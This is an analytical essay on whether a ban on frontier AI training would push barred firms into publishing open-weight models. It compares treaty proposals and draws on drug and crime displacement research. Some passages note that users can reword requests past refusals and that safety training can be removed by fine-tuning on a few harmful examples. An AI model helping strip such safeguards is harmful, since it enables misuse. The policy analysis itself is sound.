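# Whether barring firms from frontier AI training pushes their effort into open-weight releases

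## What a ban on frontier training forbids and what it leaves open

Frontier training means training a general-purpose AI model at or near the largest scale of the day. The proposed training ban would forbid companies to do this unless they work for, or hold a licence from, one international body, the joint project. The joint project would develop advanced AI on behalf of several governments, with no competitor close enough behind to pressure it to move faster. Companies outside the joint project, or barred firms, could still do other business in AI.

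A firm barred from frontier training would keep its engineers, money and chips. One objection to a ban is that the firm would use them to make models that anyone can download, so people would do more harm with AI even as the danger from the most advanced systems shrank. Whether the firm could do this depends first on the ban's wording, because a law-abiding firm can only move into activities that remain legal.

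No ban on frontier training exists, so all evidence about the effects of one is indirect. It comes from prohibitions in other fields and from the milder restrictions that AI developers have already faced.

### Training, weights and compute thresholds

A modern AI model is a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network scores better on a chosen task (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). Training usually has two stages. Pre-training sets the weights from scratch using a very large body of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the network for particular uses, and is mostly where developers teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

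Frontier training produces a file that can take thousands of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars or more to make, but costs almost nothing to copy. Aguirre points out that software crosses borders easily and its holder can modify it immediately, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to manufacture. Proposals for a ban therefore focus mainly on the chips.

A compute threshold is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic steps in one training run, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The estimated total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen of Nvidia's H100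 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP at half their peak speed, and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster a thousand times as large reaches 10²⁴ in under eighteen hours.

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that officials can apply it before the model exists. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even after it has gone on sale. By then the model may have done serious harm, or someone may have stolen the weights.

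A compute limit is an imperfect way to limit risk because compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that trend continued, in a little over six years a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. A ban with a fixed threshold would then weaken every year unless someone lowered the threshold or slowed the research behind the trend.

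### Hosted access and open weights

A developer can let the public use a model in two ways. The first is hosted access, in which the weights stay on computers the developer controls and users send requests through a website or an API (which lets other software call the model). The developer can log requests, close accounts, add filters after release or withdraw the model altogether. Scher and colleagues observe that many companies already screen use this way, for instance to catch people who want help with biological weapons. They doubt that the screening is complete, and add that users can fairly easily word a request so that a model answers what its developer trained it to refuse.

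In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and train further. The developer cannot see this use or recall the copies. Further training can also remove the refusals added in post-training, so each holder can decide whether to keep the built-in safeguards.

Belfield would let even licensed companies hold the weights of a jointly built model only if monitors watch them for unauthorised copying and for further training that adds dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues, who propose far stricter rules, concede that once developers have published weights "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", so their draft aims only to stop large modifications.

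### Misuse risk and frontier risk

Open weights matter mainly for misuse risk, the expected harm from models doing what malicious users ask, such as helping them carry out large cyberattacks or make new biological weapons. A training ban mainly targets frontier risk, the expected harm from the most capable systems themselves and from the race to build them. The main concern with these systems is that people lose control of them, which can happen without a malicious user.

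Scher and colleagues consider loss of control worse than misuse. They argue that humanity can probably survive the misuse of AI, even on an unprecedented scale, but would have no chance to recover from a system able to disempower people permanently. Readers who accept that ranking may tolerate a good deal of extra misuse in return for a lower chance of losing control, but those who think loss of control is very unlikely will not. Evidence about what barred firms do would not settle that disagreement. The two risks also overlap, since a more capable model is more useful to an attacker, and Scher and colleagues expect a general halt to reduce both.

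### The main proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes the plainest form of a ban, in which one highly secure facility may train advanced AI and a worldwide moratorium stops everyone else from doing so. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Forethought's more recent *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author presents as work in progress, also proposes a joint project. It models the project on Intelsat, the international consortium that built communications satellites, and includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI".

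Belfield wants the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies to form a public-private partnership that would gradually take over frontier training. The partnership would get the newest chips first, and perhaps in time be their only buyer, which would leave everyone else unable to train frontier models. He says explicitly that the plan would not ban private developers.

Aguirre proposes hard caps on computation and heavy legal liability. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Neither plan would set up a joint developer now, and Scher and colleagues mention a monitored global project only as a possible condition for lifting the halt. Both still belong in the comparison because the designers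 of a joint project could adopt their restrictions on outsiders.

| Proposal | Limit on training | What stays legal | Staff and investors | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP suggested | Narrow systems; general models below the limit | Non-compete clauses for scientists who leave the project; no terms for investors | No rule on publishing weights |
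| Intelsat for AGI, by Forethought | 10²⁷ FLOP, unless the project approves and oversees the run | All training up to the limit | Development contracts for existing companies; non-voting equity for companies and individuals | Two-thirds vote to publish the project's own weights; no rule for outsiders |
| Allied partnership, by Belfield | None in FLOP; priority on the newest chips | Smaller models; products built on others' models | Companies and investors may join and profit | Project weights for licensed, monitored holders only; no rule for outsiders' smaller models |
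| Caps and liability, by Aguirre | Hard caps on both training and operation | "Tool AI" that remains under human control | Profits from permitted systems; strict and sometimes personal liability for the most dangerous | Safety guarantees before deployment of the most dangerous systems |
| MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models; 10²³ for further training of existing ones; prior approval from 10²² | Small runs, approved medium runs, use of existing models, application-specific research | Monitoring of researchers' employment; owners keep their chips under inspection | No publication of prohibited research; use of weights already public continues |

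The highest limit in the table is a thousand times the lowest, and most of the well-known models of recent years fall in between. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 3×10²⁴ FLOP for training V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5×10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Belfield puts Meta's Llama 3 at 4×10²⁵. All three developers published the weights. These training runs would all have exceeded a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but stayed within one of 10²⁷.

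Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that regulators might use two thresholds, a lower one that triggers audits and reporting and a higher one that triggers prohibition, and they would reduce the limit as training methods improve. The treaty text from Forethought also allows the limit to change. Above 10²⁷ FLOP, it works more like a licensing rule than a flat ban, because a company may proceed if the project approves and overseers can verify that the model will not become able to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. Belfield's plan sets no numerical limit. The partnership would buy each new generation of chips, train on them, and pass them to licensed companies when it moves to the next generation, which he expects to happen every one to two years.

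The non-compete clauses in MAGIC bind only scientists who leave the project. An engineer the project never hired could take any job that involves training below the limit. Scher and colleagues would go much further in monitoring researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and so propose interviewing researchers, checking where they work, and placing auditors inside selected organisations. Their rules would forbid research on better methods for training general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training across scattered sites that inspectors cannot see. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks would still be allowed.

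Investors do best if the project absorbs existing companies. The Intelsat for AGI would contract development to one or more of them, and Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other founding members would hold 15 per cent, and 10 per cent would be reserved for countries in good standing. The remaining 23 per cent would be sold in stages to other members, including companies, which would receive profits but no votes. Shareholders in a firm that wins no contract could buy in, but the draft doesn't provide compensation for losses on their old shares. Belfield gives a practical reason for including companies and their backers. The technology sector makes up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so excluding firms from the profits of frontier AI could damage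 the whole stock market.

The provisions on release deal mainly with the joint project's own models. Forethought treats publishing the project's weights as a major decision, which the United States could not make alone despite its majority. The draft treaty also requires that the project's models be unable to help "rogue actors" carry out catastrophic plans, and that nobody can realistically modify them to do so. An outsider who trains a model with 9×10²⁶ FLOP and publishes it has no such duty. This gap may be an oversight in an early draft, but it also fits the author's chief concerns, which are a monopoly on AGI and the danger of one country controlling it.

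Hausenloy and colleagues briefly address misuse of models below their limit. They write that such models "take supervised actions, not autonomous ones" and are largely controllable through human oversight. This argument addresses accidents better than misuse, since oversight by the user offers no protection when the user means harm. The claim that these models act only under supervision has also become dated. Aguirre reports that by early 2025 the major companies were putting vast resources into systems that plan and act on their own.

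Two of the proposals include tools that could indirectly restrict open-weight models. Aguirre describes chip-level licensing, in which hardware runs a model only while it keeps receiving new authorisations. If widely applied, this could in principle switch off even a downloaded model, though only on chips that carry the mechanism. In a separate section on domestic regulation, Belfield suggests that regulators might come to authorise the deployment of high-risk frontier models one by one. This requirement could cover publication as well as sale, but it would have to extend to models below the frontier to affect those a barred firm may still train.

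### How much room one firm would have

A hypothetical company has 16,000 H100 chips, several hundred staff, a few large outside investors and one general-purpose model. It trained the model with 4×10²⁵ FLOP and has so far offered it only as a hosted service. The chip and FLOP figures are those Belfield gives for Llama 3. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the cluster could repeat this training run in about 29 days, but would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

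The Intelsat for AGI would hardly constrain this company. It could train a successor with up to 25 times the compute of its present model without permission, and its own chips could not come close to that limit in the time available for training. With such a high limit and no rule on release, the company could also legally keep its staff and publish the weights on the day training ended.

In Belfield's plan the company would face no legal ceiling either, and it could go on training at its present scale with the chips it has. But it could not count on buying the newest chips, and its models would fall further behind the partnership's with each generation. It might join the partnership, or stop training large models and build products on other developers' models. Under Aguirre's rules, its options would depend on the kind of system as well as its size. The company would face ordinary liability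 for a capable but narrow tool, but the strictest kind for a highly capable, general and autonomous agent, and in some cases its executives would be personally liable too. Publishing the weights of such an agent would look especially unattractive, because the company would presumably remain liable for copies it could no longer control.

MAGIC would restrict the company much more. The company trained its existing model with forty times the suggested compute limit, and the largest run it could still do would take its cluster less than a day. Most of the chips would no longer be useful for training general-purpose models, though the company could use them for narrow systems or for serving customers. Its engineers could still look for ways to get more out of 10²⁴ FLOP, since MAGIC's moratorium covers large training runs but not efficiency research. The proposal also has no rule against publishing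 the company's existing model.

The MIRI draft rules out most of these options. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the company's chips would have to be in declared facilities under inspection, where they could continue serving the existing model to customers. Any training run above 10²² FLOP, which would take this cluster about ten minutes, would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would first review the code and data and check that every technique was on an approved list. Further training of the existing model would have to stay below 10²³ FLOP, 0.25% of the compute originally used to train it. Research on more efficient training, which MAGIC leaves open as a way around a compute limit, would be illegal. The company would therefore have little room to build new general-purpose models, whether to sell or to give away. It would still have the model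 it finished before the agreement began. If it published that model's weights while governments were negotiating, the treaty could limit later changes to them but, according to its drafters, could not stop people from using them.

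## The displacement argument, premise by premise

Several of these proposals would let a barred firm publish the weights of a capable general-purpose model. The displacement argument is that a ban would cause firms to do this, and that the releases would do enough harm to outweigh the ban's benefits. Displacement is the additional activity that a restriction causes elsewhere or in another form. Developers already publish weights without a ban, so new releases after a ban would not by themselves show displacement.

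### The five premises

The joint project would take on some of the barred firms' people and machines. Investors in those firms would still want a return, so much of the rest would move to the most advanced work still legal, which is general-purpose models below the limit. A firm that can no longer sell the best model may see less reason to keep its weights secret, so more firms would publish. Anyone, including an attacker, could then download a better model than the public would otherwise have had. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

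1. Barred firms keep much of their staff, money and chips in model building.
2. They publish weights more than they would have without the ban.
3. Their releases make the best freely available models more capable than those models would otherwise be.
4. The added capability raises misuse risk.
5. The rise in misuse risk is large compared with the frontier risk that the ban removes, and governments cannot cheaply prevent it.

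All five premises have to hold for the argument to defeat the case for a ban. If only the fifth fails, the ban still has a real drawback, but governments should accept it or pay for a remedy.

Premise 1 concerns model building, which is only part of the AI industry. Under Belfield's plan, a company that sells a tax-advice service built on the partnership's model would stay in the industry but have no weights of its own to publish. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests a similar arrangement, in which many companies could adapt a single project's models and compete to sell access to them. If the project kept control of the weights, these companies would employ many engineers without adding to the supply of open models.

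The ban works against premise 3 because firms can't publish models they are barred from training. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, new open models would have to improve through better methods rather than larger training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's chatbots), cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would let a firm limited to 10²⁴ FLOP match a model that now takes about 7×10²⁴, slightly more than the estimated training computation for gpt-oss-120B. Barred firms might also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Outsiders could try this with the joint project's models if the project sold public access to them.

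Open models would also have kept improving without a ban. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that is right, a firm that published its leading closed model on the day a ban began would give the public a capability that open models would otherwise have reached within about a year. After that, if the ban set a low limit, the best open model might well be weaker than it would have been without a ban. The rise in capability that premise 3 describes could therefore be temporary.

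Premise 4 is easiest to defend where a release goes well beyond what is already public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Models are also harder to fix after release. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an update to an open-weight model helps only if downstream developers adopt it, whereas a company that hosts its model can fix it for every user at once.

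But an attacker gains little from another model that is no better than those already available. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical, unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting that biological work requires. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Two open-weight models already available from Chinese companies, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed comparably. On this one measure, open models were already close to the closed frontier before gpt-oss-120B was released.

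It also matters where the ban sets its compute limit. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes open release only for the most capable of its three tiers of system. It would keep the lower tiers open to allow private local use, research, independent audits and adaptation to languages that commercial models serve badly. Someone with this view might welcome most of what barred firms could publish under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but would have more reason to worry under a limit of 10²⁷.

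Premise 5 depends partly on how the ban is written. A treaty could include a rule on publishing weights, which law-abiding firms would have to follow. Anyone using the displacement argument against every possible ban therefore has to show that such a rule would fail or have too many drawbacks. They don't need to show this if they are only arguing against a ban that has no rule on release.

### Who argues something like this

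Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, comes closest. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes mainly about countries and organisations that cannot train large models. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access to models without offering a supervised alternative, people will still obtain the technology, but through channels nobody monitors. Gomes expects more unofficial use inside organisations, more dependence on foreign cloud companies, and a shift of users to providers outside Western regulation.

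These results depend on what governments offer instead. If governments combine restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, Gomes expects more of the activity to stay where auditors can see it, though people who want to escape oversight would still leave. Gomes would rather let developers distribute weights widely and have security features built into the chips check how people use them.

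All of this is about restricted access to models, whereas a training ban restricts who may build them. Gomes also values open-weight models because they give poorer countries a capability those countries could not build, and worries about what happens when governments restrict them, whereas in the displacement argument they are the harmful outcome. Gomes does accept that open weights also let people remove safeguards, and calls the benefit and the risk inseparable.

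The closest Gomes comes to an example of developers changing their behavior is R1, a model that DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025 while under export restrictions on advanced chips. Gomes concludes that such restrictions alone cannot prevent highly capable models, and that open weights can spread capability to people cut off from the best hardware. Both conclusions could be right even if the restrictions did not influence DeepSeek's decision to release the weights. R1 would support premise 2 only with evidence that DeepSeek would have kept the model closed if it could have bought all the chips it wanted.

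Gomes also says that licensing, export controls and limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but that without other forms of oversight, displacement "may" offset the gain. Premise 5 is much stronger, because it requires the added misuse risk to be large compared with a reduction in the danger from the most advanced systems, which Gomes does not try to estimate.

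Gomes cites evidence that weakens premise 4. Qi and colleagues (2024) undid a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for under $0.20. This worked on both Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers train further through a paid service. A barred firm that kept its weights private but sold this kind of service would also create some misuse risk, so publishing the weights adds less risk than a comparison with a perfectly controlled model would suggest. However, the models tested are old, and a host can at least inspect customers' training data and close accounts.

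Among writers who discuss limits on training, Scher and colleagues make the most similar argument. They argue that AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They too claim that a training ban would displace effort, but into research rather than publication, and their main fear is that this research would lead to superintelligence. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary in this case.

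The joint-project proposals contain much less on this question. Hausenloy and colleagues want "nonproliferation of AI models" outside MAGIC, but they pursue it through limits on training runs and chips. They do not consider whether the moratorium would lead firms to publish more of the smaller models it permits.

The 2024 note from Forethought is more critical of centralisation. It concludes, with a great deal of uncertainty, that merging the Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Its discussion of how dangerous models could spread focuses on theft. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but thieves would have a stronger motive. The comparison leaves out weights that excluded firms publish.

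The five premises therefore go further than any of these sources. They apply Gomes's idea that restriction can move risk somewhere with less supervision to companies that a treaty has barred from frontier training.

### What is easily mistaken for displacement

The argument is about displaced supply, meaning that developers build or publish models they otherwise would not. Three other developments can look much the same to outside observers.

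**Some open-weight releases would have happened anyway.** Many companies support open weights even without a ban. In July 2026, Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets it as an attempt to dissuade the American government from limiting such models on safety grounds. The letter also defended distillation as a normal technique. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

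Signing the letter took little effort, and not every signatory trains large models. Some have other reasons to support open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people run them on. If OpenAI released another open-weight model a year into a training ban, the ban might not be the cause, since OpenAI had already released gpt-oss-120B in 2025 and then signed the letter. A closed developer's first open-weight release after being barred would be better evidence of displacement, particularly if similar companies inside the joint project kept their models closed.

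**Users switching to open models.** When people lose access to a hosted model and download an open one instead, demand shifts without anyone building anything new. Most of Gomes's evidence concerns this kind of switching. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers, where no cloud company could see what they were doing. Gomes also cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

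The Gartner figure shows that many employees ignore the rules, but not how many used the tools before they were prohibited or whether the prohibition reduced that number. It also includes hosted chatbots, which are unrelated to open weights. A training ban need not take away hosted services, since firms could keep serving the models they already have.

Displaced demand can still do harm, because a person whose requests a hosted service would have blocked may succeed with a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Displaced demand could also lead to displaced supply if having more users made publishing weights more rewarding, but showing this would take evidence beyond download figures.

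A barred firm might move to a country outside the treaty and continue frontier training there. This would be a serious failure of the ban, because the frontier risk would move with the firm instead of falling. But the move need not change the supply of open models, since the firm could keep its weights as secret as before.

The proposals cover relocation much more than open release. Hausenloy and colleagues would withhold advanced chips, their designs and the equipment to make them from countries that do not sign or do not comply, and Scher and colleagues would start with similar export controls. Forethought's draft treaty would exclude uncooperative countries from all AI-related trade. These measures could keep firms from leaving, but they could also strengthen the displacement argument, because a firm that cannot move is more likely to look for something legal to do at home.

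### A simple sum

A short formula shows how the first two premises fit together. Let *E* be the effort that the ban frees, meaning the staff time, money and chips that barred firms would have put into frontier training. The joint project absorbs a share *a* of it, or that share leaves AI altogether, so (1 − *a*)*E* stays with firms outside the project. Of this remainder, a share *u* goes into models whose weights the firms publish. Without the ban, a share *u*₀ of the original *E* would have gone into such models anyway. The change in open effort is then

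*E*[(1 − *a*)*u* − *u*₀].

Neither *a* nor *u* covers the firms' other options, such as closed models below the limit, narrow tools, and products built on the project's models. The table shows the formula's results for invented numbers, with *E* set to 100 units.

| Case | *a* | *u* | *u*₀ | Open effort with the ban | Open effort without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project absorbs less than half | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 18 | 5 | +13 |
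| Project absorbs nearly everything | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Firms already publish a good deal | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 18 | 20 | −2 |

When the project absorbs 40 per cent of the effort, the ban more than triples the amount that goes into open models. When it absorbs 90 per cent, open effort falls because too few firms remain outside, even though those firms are six times as inclined to publish as before. With these values of *u* and *u*₀, the two effects cancel when *a* is 1 − 0.05/0.3, or about 83 per cent. In the last case, the project again absorbs 40 per cent, but the firms would have put a fifth of their effort into open models without the ban, so the ban reduces open effort.

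A ban's designers have some influence over *a*. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to attract the best researchers through its funding, reputation and exclusive resources. The Intelsat-style project that Forethought proposed in 2026 would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would occupy many chips as well as people. But Belfield warns that the security needed to keep out foreign spies would probably severely damage recruitment and retention. Staff in secure government facilities often work in cramped, windowless rooms, leave their phones outside, and answer questions about their finances and sexual preferences.

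A single value of *a* also hides differences between the three resources. The project might hire nearly all the leading researchers but leave most of the older chips with their owners. The firms would then have plenty of computing power but few people able to use it well, so the chips would contribute less than the formula suggests. The opposite could happen under Belfield's plan if the partnership bought all the newest chips while many engineers stayed where they were.

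A more serious limit is that the formula adds up effort, whereas misuse may depend on the single best open model. Suppose the best open model scores 70 on a test of dangerous capability, and ten barred firms each publish a model that scores 60. Open effort has risen a great deal, but an attacker who can already download the better model gains almost nothing. If one firm instead publishes a model that scores 80, the attacker gains immediately, even if total open effort has fallen. Total effort would still have some effect, since more developers might produce models that are cheaper to run or easier to modify, but it does little to predict the worst attacks.

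The formula also leaves out models that firms finished before the ban. A firm would only need to upload a file to release one, so the release would add almost nothing to open effort. But under a strict limit on new training, that model could be the most capable open model for years.

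## What drug enforcement and crime prevention show about displacement

Drug-policy experts call displacement the balloon effect, because a squeezed balloon bulges somewhere else. Their usual example is coca, the plant used to make cocaine. In the 1990s, eradication campaigns in Peru and Bolivia pushed coca growing into Colombia. Colombia destroyed coca on a large scale in the 2000s, and cultivation expanded again in Peru and Bolivia. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, cites descriptive evidence that total cultivation did not change.

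The usual explanation for the displacement of drug crops is price. *Popping the Balloon Effect* (Windle and Farrell, 2012) reproduces a United Nations Development Programme account in which eradication temporarily cuts supply, and the resulting rise in price encourages people elsewhere to plant, which costs little where nobody has clear title to the land. Cultivation can shift without any farmer moving, because a Peruvian grower may give up for good while a Colombian who has never grown coca starts.

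Windle and Farrell think the balloon metaphor is misleading, because a balloon holds the same amount of air when squeezed. Traffickers who lose their preferred route need new contacts and methods, which take time and money to develop, and some shrink their business or quit. Enforcement can also reduce activity it didn't target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. For example, if police discover how smugglers hide drugs on one route, smugglers may stop using that method on other routes too.

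### How often displacement occurs

Criminologists distinguish displacement by place, time, target, method and type of offence. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for all five in 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a setting to make a crime harder or less rewarding. The table pairs their counts, as published in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, with a possible counterpart for a barred firm.

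| What changes | Example from drug markets | Possible counterpart for a barred firm | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Dealers move to another street corner | Frontier training moves to a country outside the treaty | 23% of 272 tests | 37% |
| Time | Dealers work different hours | A large training run starts earlier, before the ban | 36% of 31 tests | 16% |
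| Target | Dealers look for different customers | The firm sells to customers the joint project neglects | 33% of 80 tests | 24% |
| Method | Smugglers hide drugs differently | The firm gets more capability from less computation | 22% of 49 tests | 12% |
| Type of offence | Traffickers switch to another drug | The firm turns from frontier training to open-weight releases | 26% of 140 tests | 16% |

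Across all the tests, Guerette and Bowers observed displacement 26 per cent of the time and diffusion 27 per cent. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the size of the effects. In these, when crime moved to other places, it rose there by less, on average, than it fell where the measure applied.

These percentages are shares of tests, not of crimes, so they don't show that a quarter of the prevented crime moved or that a quarter of a barred firm's effort would go into open models. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded only whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the numbers are a general guide. The true rate of displacement may be higher, because researchers can miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or take up a crime that victims rarely report.

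The displacement argument concerns the last row of the table, where displacement appeared more often than diffusion. For place, diffusion appeared more often. Nearly half of all the tests were about place, and so is some of the most reassuring later work. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that diffusion was more likely. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of measures covering larger areas, also found displacement uncommon. But a finding that burglars rarely move to the next neighbourhood is weak evidence about a firm that stays where it is and changes what it does.

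Offenders do not always switch to another type of crime either. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes how security measures at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles reduced crime there in the early 1990s, with no evidence that robbers turned to banks instead. In London, the police used patrols and street closures to break up a street prostitution market. Many of the women gave up prostitution because they had been in it only for the easy money.

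### Trafficking routes in Mexico

Drug markets may be a harder case than cash machines, because buyers keep paying and traffickers earn enough to adapt. They are also hard to study because governments choose where to crack down, so a place might have both many police operations and much trafficking for the same underlying reason.

Dell dealt with this problem by using close elections. Mexico's National Action Party (PAN) led a federal campaign against traffickers from December 2006, and its mayors were more likely than others to ask for federal help. Dell compared 70 municipalities where the PAN narrowly won the mayor's office in 2007 or 2008 with 82 where it narrowly lost, all by margins of at most five percentage points. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 25 earlier characteristics, such as income, population and turnout, which suggests that PAN wins in these places were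 close to random.

Dell built a model of the Mexican road network to find out where the drugs went. The model calculated the shortest route from each drug-producing municipality to a border crossing or port. Whenever a PAN mayor took office after a close win, Dell treated that municipality as closed and used the model to find the next shortest route. Dell then checked whether the predicted detours matched police records elsewhere.

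When a municipality gained a predicted trafficking route, the monthly chance that authorities seized Mexican-produced drugs there rose from 5.4 to 7 per cent, and the value of the seizures rose by about 18 per cent. The monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8 to 6.2 per cent.

Seizures of cocaine, which enters Mexico at different points and generally travels by other roads, did not rise along with the rest. This suggests that the other seizures rose because there were more drugs to seize, not because police were more watchful. The result also held when Dell left out municipalities next to a close PAN win, where federal forces might have been active anyway. It was weaker in a larger sample that included elections up to 2010, and the increase in the value of seizures was no longer statistically significant.

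Dell has good evidence that crackdowns diverted drugs but could not estimate what share moved, because no data existed on how much had travelled on each road beforehand or what fraction the police caught. Other evidence on Mexico also suggests that the movement was partial. InSight Crime reports drug-policy researcher Peter Reuter's view that trafficking spread into Central America without leaving Mexico, which remained the main transit point for cocaine entering the United States.

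Violence also rose in the municipalities where the crackdowns took place. They had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 people each year than municipalities where the PAN narrowly lost. Dell attributes this to rival gangs fighting over valuable territory after arrests weakened the local gang.

### From OxyContin to heroin

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its dose over twelve hours. People who misused it often crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and misuse fell by about 40 per cent over four years. In the same period, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

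Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the new pill caused the rise in heroin deaths. The change was national, but it should have mattered most in states where many people had misused the old version. Before 2010, the level and trend of heroin deaths were nearly the same in states with high and low misuse. Afterwards, deaths rose most where misuse had been highest. Each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Extrapolated nationally, this would account for up to 80 per cent of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

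Alpert and colleagues found no change in total overdose deaths after the reformulation of OxyContin, because the extra heroin deaths largely offset the lives saved. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. They also found that heroin deaths grew faster where heroin and opioids had been easier to get before the reformulation.

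The longer-term result was worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the more exposed states for longer and found disproportionate increases in deaths from fentanyl and cocaine as well. They conclude that the shift to illegal suppliers raised the overall death rate by helping illegal markets grow.

Some dispute that the new pill was the main cause. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the research on policy and heroin use limited and mixed, and cites studies that date the switch to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but point out that an earlier start does not explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010. Alpert also said, in comments published by the American Economic Association, that the new pill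 might later prevent harm by leading fewer people to start misusing opioids.

Displacement can cancel the benefit of a restriction even if most people don't switch. Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes. A third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of that third, or about 23 per cent of everyone surveyed, had moved to heroin. If a quarter of users switched to a drug that was four times as deadly per user and the rest stopped, deaths would not fall at all. Someone defending a training ban therefore cannot dismiss the displacement argument just by showing that most of the effort would go somewhere other than open-weight releases.

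The parallel with AI has an important limit, however, because OxyContin's users changed drugs but Purdue Pharma did not start selling heroin. The users' switch resembles displaced demand for AI models, while the argument is about displaced supply. Alpert and colleagues cite methamphetamine as a case where producers adapted. When governments restricted particular ingredients, producers switched to unregulated ones, and the restrictions affected prices only briefly. A barred firm would be adapting in a similar way if it used better algorithms to make up for a limit on computation.

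### The conditions for large displacement

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether displacement occurs depends largely on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether opportunities are nearby. Together with the drug studies, these factors suggest that displacement is largest when demand holds steady, switching is easy, the people and organisations involved keep operating, and a close substitute exists.

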